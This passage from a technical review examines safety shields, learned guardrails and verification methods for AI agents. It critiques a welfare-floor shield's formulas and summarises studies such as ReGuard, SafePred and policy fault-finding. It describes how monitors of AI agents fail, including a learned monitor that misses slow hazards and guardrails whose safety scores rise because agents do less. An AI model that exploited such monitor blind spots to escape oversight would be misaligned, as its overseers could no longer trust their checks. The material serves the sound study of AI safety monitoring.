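The proof also limits the chance of error to δ only for one action in one state, so the chance that some bad action is allowed can grow with the number of decisions. A designer who distrusts the agent should divide δ among all the actions and decisions. This changes the bound little because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

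### A slip in the restricted policy

Once the planner has found the allowed actions, the agent's policy π has to be restricted to them. Let Π(s) be the total probability π gives the allowed actions. When Π(s) lies between 0 and 1, the paper's formula for the restricted policy divides the probability of each allowed action by 1 − Π(s).

Suppose an agent gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the test blocks the second. Π, the total probability of the allowed actions, is then 0.7. The printed formula divides by 1 − Π, which gives 1.67 and 0.67, and these can't be probabilities. Dividing by Π instead gives 0.71 and 0.29, which sum to 1. The values from the printed formula sum to Π / (1 − Π), so it is right only when Π is one half. The formula would be correct if Π stood for the *blocked* probability, which suggests a simple slip. The error doesn't affect the safety theorem,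 which depends only on which actions have a positive probability.

### Rare disasters in a good average

The condition averages over outcomes. An action with a 98% chance of a future worth 10 and a 2% chance of one worth 0 has an average value of 9.8, so it meets a floor of 6. If the agent keeps taking such actions, the risk adds up, as it does for the delivery robot on the ledge. The same floor also permits a single action with a 40% chance of a future worth 0, if the other 60% leads to a future worth 10.

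A designer who finds this unacceptable can call a state unsafe when the best value attainable from it is below ω, and then apply the earlier tests. An absolute shield would block the action because of the outcome with probability 0.02, and a risk budget would limit how often the agent may take it. However, both tests require knowing the individual outcomes, and a planner that samples 50 next states has a 36% chance of missing this one.

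### Futures that the agent never pursues

V\*(s′) is what the *best* policy could achieve from the next state, but the agent in charge may do something else. Suppose the agent can either carry out a reform, after which every year has a welfare of 1, or postpone it, which gives a welfare of 0 this year and the same choice next year. The best policy from next year is worth 10, so postponing has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and passes the test if the margin is at most 2.6. An agent that postpones the reform every year then passes every test, while welfare stays at 0 forever.

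Absolute shields also rely on there being a safe policy from the next state on, but they keep the agent to safe actions at every later step. The welfare test does not, because it ensures only that good futures remain possible.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) guarantees a minimum expected safety for the filtered policy itself, in language models that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The filter scores a partial text by the expected safety of the completed text if the original model finishes it, and permits only tokens that keep this score at or above a floor c. The paper proves that the expected safety of the filtered model's own output then stays at or above c at every point. The postponing agent would fail this kind of test because its own future has zero value.

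If the value starts at or above c, this filter also always leaves at least one token to choose. The value before a token is the average of the values after each token the model might choose, so if that average is at least c, at least one token keeps the value at or above c. However, the designer has to estimate how this particular model would continue, and a new model needs a new estimate. The floor still applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out rare disasters.

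### When no action passes

If the agent assigns zero probability to every allowed action, the restricted policy does nothing. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a poor world model leads to this result, because a large margin excludes every action. They add that when the policy stops, there is a high probability that society is not in a destructive state, meaning one from which no policy can reach the floor. Their definition doesn't support this, because the previous action may have been the one with a 40% chance of a worthless future.

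The agent can also run out of allowed actions in a state that is still above the floor. Suppose the floor is 6, the best attainable future is worth 6.3, and the only action gives a welfare of 1 now and a future worth 5.89 afterwards. That action isn't allowed because 5.89 is below the floor. This can't happen with safety in the absolute sense, where every safe state has a safe action.

Doing nothing also has consequences. Old tax rates stay in force during a recession, and a car whose driver stops steering keeps moving. A designer should therefore include "do nothing" among the actions, list its outcomes and test it like the others. If every action fails the test, including this one, the agent needs a fallback, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

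### A guardrail that learns to recover

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to stopping. Most guardrails for language models flag a bad output and refuse to continue. Their guardrail, ReGuard, predicts whether an agent's proposed action will lead to a later violation and, if so, substitutes a recovery action. It is a post-shield that uses a learned test instead of a computed one.

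The designer supplies a margin function ℓ(s), which gives the distance to failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cost of the items in the cart. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent does all it can to avoid failure. If this value is negative, failure is unavoidable.

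Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to estimate the safety value of each action from a text description of the situation. The model learned by trial and error in a simulator, from the margins that followed its actions. The guardrail intervenes when the model's estimate for the agent's action is negative, and it bases the recovery on the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't need access to the agent's internals.

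In the main test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and a model chooses at each step whether to steer left, right or straight on. The table shows the results for several models that steered throughout with the goal of keeping the car safe.

| Model | Reached the goal | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail given the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
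| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on real consequences clearly helped. Newer models have since overtaken the general-purpose ones, and GPT-5 was run with reduced reasoning, so the lower rows are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

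ReGuard also protected three other language models of different sizes, intervening only when its estimate was negative, and achieved the highest success rate with each. A comparison guardrail, trained to predict only whether the *next* step would fail, had fewer failures, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it raised an alarm. Its success rate was no better than that of the unprotected agents. Adding a good recovery policy to it made little difference because, like the next-state check, it raised the alarm when the car could no longer avoid the obstacle.

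The shopping test was much smaller, with eight starting carts. The agent had to bring each cart's total under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, the untrained version of the same model with five, and GPT-4o with seven.

In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. With its advice, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. For a driver who listened only to urgent advice, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. Pandya and colleagues gave the guardrail the correct manoeuvre, so the results show how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it could choose the manoeuvre itself.

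### Why a learned monitor gives weaker assurance

A computed safe set comes with a proof that every allowed action leads to a state with another allowed action, whereas ReGuard's estimates come with measured error rates. In the driving test, ReGuard blocked only 1% of the actions after which the best recovery could still have kept the car safe. But it also blocked only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed, and let the rest through because it overestimated its ability to recover. A shield's guarantee depends on every step being safe, so a single error of this kind invalidates it.

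The training method can also make the monitor miss slow hazards, even if learning is perfect. To make learning stable, Pandya and colleagues discount the safety value with a factor of 0.99, which mixes a little of the current margin into the value at each step. Suppose an unavoidable failure, with a margin of −1, follows k steps with a margin of 1. The discounted value is then 1 − 2 × 0.99ᵏ, which turns positive at k = 69, so the monitor would classify a certain failure as safe. This could matter for an agent that is slowly emptying a bank account, though it hardly matters for a car that is seconds from an obstacle.

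The driving simulation was deterministic, so the tests don't show how ReGuard handles actions with uncertain outcomes. Its equation averages the future safety value over outcomes, so a large margin in most outcomes can hide a rare failure, as in the welfare test. Pandya and colleagues also note that the method needs a simulator that reliably detects when harm occurs, which many tasks lack, and that each guardrail is trained for only one fixed safety rule.

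### Guardrails from 2026

A language model can also serve as the world model, without a simulator. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. The paper's example is an agent that changes the system's Python version to get a project running, which looks harmless but later breaks other services. For each proposed action, the world model describes in words the next screen and the longer-term effects, and lists the safety policies that the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the violations into a score, and the agent may choose only actions that score below a threshold. If none qualifies, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

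Chen and colleagues report a safety performance of over 97.6% on two benchmarks. However, the threshold limits a severity score rather than the probability of harm, and nothing bounds the prediction error.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such predictions are what makes agents safer. They compared four agents with and without a guardrail that had to approve actions before execution. The table gives each result without the guardrail, then with it. The first two columns are scores out of 100 on digital office work, and the last is the percentage of simulated household tasks that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

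| Agent | Keeping to the rules | Completing the task | Safe household tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8; 85.1 | 83.6; 82.4 | 23.0; 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5; 72.2 | 88.1; 88.2 | 20.4; 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4; 74.5 | 85.7; 77.3 | 28.3; 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5; 78.3 | 89.8; 85.2 | 27.5; 26.0 |

With the guardrail, all four agents followed the rules better in the office tasks, but three of them completed fewer household tasks safely. The guardrail also used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks and three times as many in the household ones. In separate tests on recorded runs, several models missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action.

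Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions with irrelevant text. For the Qwen agent, the rule-keeping score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5 points. When they inverted the predictions, rule-keeping reached 90.1 and task completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets little done breaks few rules, so a high safety score alone is poor evidence that a guardrail can predict harm. Even when they first ran each action in a separate copy of the environment, so that its immediate result was known, violations occurred later in the run.

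*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) computes an explicit bound on the risk of irreversible harm. It treats the language model as a controller and the surrounding software as the system under control. It derives a set of plausible models of that system from ordinary logs, and the bound covers the whole set. With a chosen confidence, the bound holds for every controller that the filter admits, so the designer can replace the language model without repeating the analysis. The paper tests one filter, built from the logs of a scripted agent, on that agent and on three language models. The bound comes closer than a learned monitor to what a black-box agent requires, because it doesn't assume that the agent will follow the best policy. But logs only provide information about actions already tried, and a language model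 may propose tool calls that a scripted agent never made.

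## Checking a policy that has already been trained

A designer may inherit a policy that someone trained without a shield, perhaps with a penalty that was too small. Running the policy and counting failures shows how often it fails, but not which decision to change. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for finding that decision. The procedure needs a model that lists each action's possible outcomes, but not their probabilities. It searches for runs that end in an unsafe state, works out which states on those runs were safe, and reports where the policy chose an action that could lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

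### Searching for runs that fail

Suppose a trained delivery robot always chooses "ledge" in the hall and "back" on the wet ramp. Each ledge trip has a 2% risk of a fall, so 100 random trips will probably include at least one fall. If the robot slips only one time in a million, that many trips will almost certainly include no falls.

Jain and colleagues' program therefore picks the outcomes itself. It starts in a random state and lets the policy choose each action. Then it estimates how close each possible next state is to breaking the rule and picks the closest. For a truck that must not drive past the end of a line, the estimate could be the distance to the end. If several states are equally close, the program follows the policy further ahead, through all possible outcomes, until one state is closest or an unsafe state appears. If the ramp and the ledge's end look equally close to a fall,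 the program checks two steps ahead from the hall and finds the fall, however rare the slip is.

The researchers tested neural network policies on 13 kinds of task, with 1,000 attempts for each combination of policy and program version. In most tasks with uncertain outcomes, guided choices found many more failing runs than random ones. Unlimited lookahead worked best but took by far the longest. No version found a failing run in the block-stacking tasks. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) also found that guided testing beat random testing in every task except a simulated lunar lander, where the two did equally well.

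### Finding the decision to blame

Most decisions on a failing run may be harmless. Jain and colleagues call a state a *bug* if it is safe but the policy can fail from there. If a car accelerates towards a wall, its state when it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, although there was nothing wrong with the turn. The narrower term *fault* refers to a safe state together with the policy's action there, when that action can lead to an unsafe state.

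The program checks a failing run from the end backwards, so that it can reuse earlier results. For the delivery robot, it finds:

| State | Policy's action | Is the state safe? | Fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall | (none) | no, it breaks the rule | no |
| Wet ramp | Back | no, both actions can end in a fall | no |
| Hall | Ledge | yes, because of the detour | yes, the robot may slip onto the ramp |

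Replacing "ledge" with "detour" in the hall prevents every fall. "Back" was the last action before the fall, but no other action on the ramp is safer. Switching from "back" to "forward" would raise the risk on the ramp from 0.2 to 0.5, and the robot would still take the ledge.

Choosing "ledge" is a fault even when no slip occurs, because the definition covers every possible outcome. No choice on the ramp is a fault, not even "forward", because the ramp isn't a safe state. The analysis therefore doesn't help a designer choose the lesser risk in a dangerous state.

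Jain and colleagues' best algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one, which is useful to anyone who has to repair the policy.

Another test is whether a state is "r-safe", which means that some policy avoids harm while departing from the trained one at most r times in any run. This measures how much of the trained policy has to change, but it can overstate the amount. The delivery robot would have to depart from its policy on every delivery, so the hall isn't r-safe for any finite r, even though the designer only has to change one entry in the policy.

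### Deciding whether a state is safe

The analysis must repeatedly decide whether any policy could stay safe from a given state. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) compares three algorithms for this. In the table, a transition is one possible outcome of one action in one state.

| Algorithm | Running time at best, if a safe policy exists | Running time at worst |
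| --- | --- | --- |
| Prop-U | number of unsafe states | number of transitions |
| TarjanSafe | number of states that the smallest safe policy can visit | exponential in the size of the model |
| iPI | same as TarjanSafe | number of transitions × number of states |

Prop-U is the linear-time backward calculation that also produces absolute shields. It has the best worst-case running time, but it has to start from a list of all unsafe states. Schmalz and Jain's models have up to 80 integer variables with values up to 70, and Prop-U ran out of memory while listing these states. A compressed version ran out of memory after a few rounds.

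TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues introduced, searches forwards from the state being checked. It picks an action, checks every outcome in the same way, and tries another action if any outcome is unsafe. If an outcome is a state already on the current path, the agent may be able to repeat that loop forever, so TarjanSafe provisionally accepts it. In the hall, "detour" leads straight back to the hall, so TarjanSafe finishes after one action if it tries "detour" first.

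Provisional acceptance can also make TarjanSafe extremely slow, because the algorithm can't record a state on a loop as safe until it has finished with the state where the loop began. Schmalz and Jain construct a model with a start state, several layers of two states each, and an end state that leads back to the start. Every action may lead to either state in the next layer. Nothing in this model is unsafe, but TarjanSafe follows every path separately. With 30 layers, the model has 62 states and over a billion paths. Schmalz and Jain state that the worst case takes at least 2ᵐ steps for m actions. With d layers, their example has 2ᵈ paths and 2d + 2 actions, so it supports a lower bound of only about the square root of 2ᵐ, which is still exponential.

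The iPI ("improved policy iteration") algorithm also searches forwards, but it visits each state at most once per pass. When every action in a state has a bad outcome, it marks the state permanently. It then makes another pass, because it may already have accepted a state that leads to the marked one. Every pass except the last marks at least one new state, so the algorithm makes at most one more pass than there are states. On the model with 30 layers, one pass over the 62 states is enough.

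The technical report's pseudocode seems to contain a mistake. It triggers another pass whenever iPI reaches *any* marked state, even one marked in an earlier pass. If iPI tried "ledge" first in the hall, it would reach the marked ramp on every pass and never stop. Triggering another pass only for newly marked states fixes this.

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, TarjanSafe decided almost all states within a fraction of a second. LRTDP, a general planning algorithm, did slightly better only on the hardest unsafe states. On scaled-up versions of these tasks, Schmalz and Jain found no significant difference between TarjanSafe and iPI, which solved almost all problems within a second. They then added a task based on Flappy Bird, in which a bird circles a track with obstacles and each move up or down may also carry it forward. On safe states in this task, iPI scaled exponentially better than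 TarjanSafe. On unsafe states, the two were about equally fast, because the search can stop before following every path.

Prop-U is a good choice when the model fits in memory, since one calculation classifies every state and also provides a shield. iPI is the better default for checking a few states in a much larger model. TarjanSafe is about as fast when safe loops are easy to find, but the designer rarely knows in advance whether they are.

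### Keeping a policy safe while retraining it

A policy without faults can acquire new ones when someone retrains it for another task. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, present a method that prevents this for neural network policies:

1. The designer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. A program lists all states of the original task that have at least one such action.
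2. The program computes a range around each of the network's weights. For any weights within these ranges, the network's most likely action in every listed state has a safe label.
3. During retraining, the program moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit.

The program verifies the ranges using the total probability that the network gives to the safe actions. If a state has k safe actions and their total probability exceeds k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(k + 1), so the most likely action is safe. With three safe actions, for example, the total must exceed 75%.

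The guarantee covers the original task, as long as the agent always takes its most likely action. It doesn't cover hazards that exist only in the new task, or exploration during retraining, when the agent picks actions at random.

The labels have the same weakness as the next-state check, because "ledge" is labeled safe and both actions on the ramp are labeled unsafe. The theorem assumes that every listed state has an action with a safe label, so it doesn't apply to the delivery robot. Like Tumato's requirement of a complete policy, this assumption rules out every model with dangerous states. If the designer removed the ramp from the list to get a certificate, the method could certify a policy that takes the ledge.

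Anisimov and colleagues suggest, as future work, taking the labels from a shield. The hall would then be on the list, with "detour" as its only safe action. The designer could leave the ramp off the list, because a robot that starts in the hall and takes only safe actions never reaches the ramp.

The experiments used two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes in the ice, and in Poisoned Apple it must collect the safe apples and leave the poisoned ones. The new task moved the holes or apples. The table compares SafeAdapt with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the original task. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

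| Task and method | Original task: listed states with a safe choice | Original task: safe runs | Original task: reward | New task: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
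| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, unrestricted retraining led to wrong choices in only 12% of the listed states, but that was enough to make nine of the ten policies fail on the original task. SafeAdapt kept the original task fully safe on lakes of up to 8 by 8 squares, but did slightly worse on the new task at the largest size.

These tasks are small because the method needs a complete list of the states that have an unsafe action. For larger networks, the verified ranges may become too narrow to be useful. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the ranges contain a policy that performs well on the new task.

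### Tests and proofs

In Poisoned Apple, all three methods produced only safe runs, although two of them left unsafe choices in 7% of the listed states. The runs didn't pass through those states, so a designer who only watched the runs would have noticed no difference between the methods.

Tests with random starts and outcomes can put an upper limit on the failure rate. After 10,000 independent runs without a failure, the rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But a policy that fails at that rate has a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 runs. Guided tests are better at finding failures, but they don't give such a limit because the testing program doesn't pick outcomes as often as they really occur.

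Cascioli, Jain and colleagues prove in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* that a policy without *faults* is safe if every starting state is safe. If a starting state is unsafe, the policy may be unsafe even without faults. For example, a robot that starts on the ramp and takes detours from then on commits no fault, but it may fall on its first move. If the detour had a one-in-a-million chance of a fall, no state would be safe, so even choosing "ledge" would not be a fault.

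A proof of safety has to cover every state that the policy can reach from any starting state, through any foreseeable outcome. If the robot starts in the hall and always takes the detour, the hall is the only such state. Larger models have too many reachable states to list. One method instead puts states into groups and computes which groups the policy can reach. These groups cover every state the policy can reach and may include some it can't, so the policy is safe if none of them contains an unsafe state. If one does, the program checks whether the run leading to it can really happen and, if not, divides the groups more finely. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, extends this method from lists of outcomes to probabilities.

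Cascioli and colleagues test, repair and verify policies made of decision trees, whose scores are added up for each action. After each round of tests, their program changes these scores as little as possible so that the policy picks a different action in every faulty state found so far. The new action may be faulty too, so the program tests again. When it finds no new fault, a verifier attempts a proof, and any failing run it finds goes back into the analysis.

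The paper lists results for 21 policies. The verifier proved six of the repaired policies safe. It ran out of time or memory on eight others, so they have no proof, although the measured share of starting states from which each could fail was 0.0%.

A truck-driving task on icy roads shows that a policy can pass testing and still be unsafe. The original policy could fail from every starting state tested. After it was repaired until tests found no more faults, it could still fail from 29.3% of the starting states. When the program also used the verifier, it found the remaining faults and, after about six hours of verification, produced a policy that the verifier proved safe. That policy reached its goal in 13.8% of runs, compared with 17.2% for the original.
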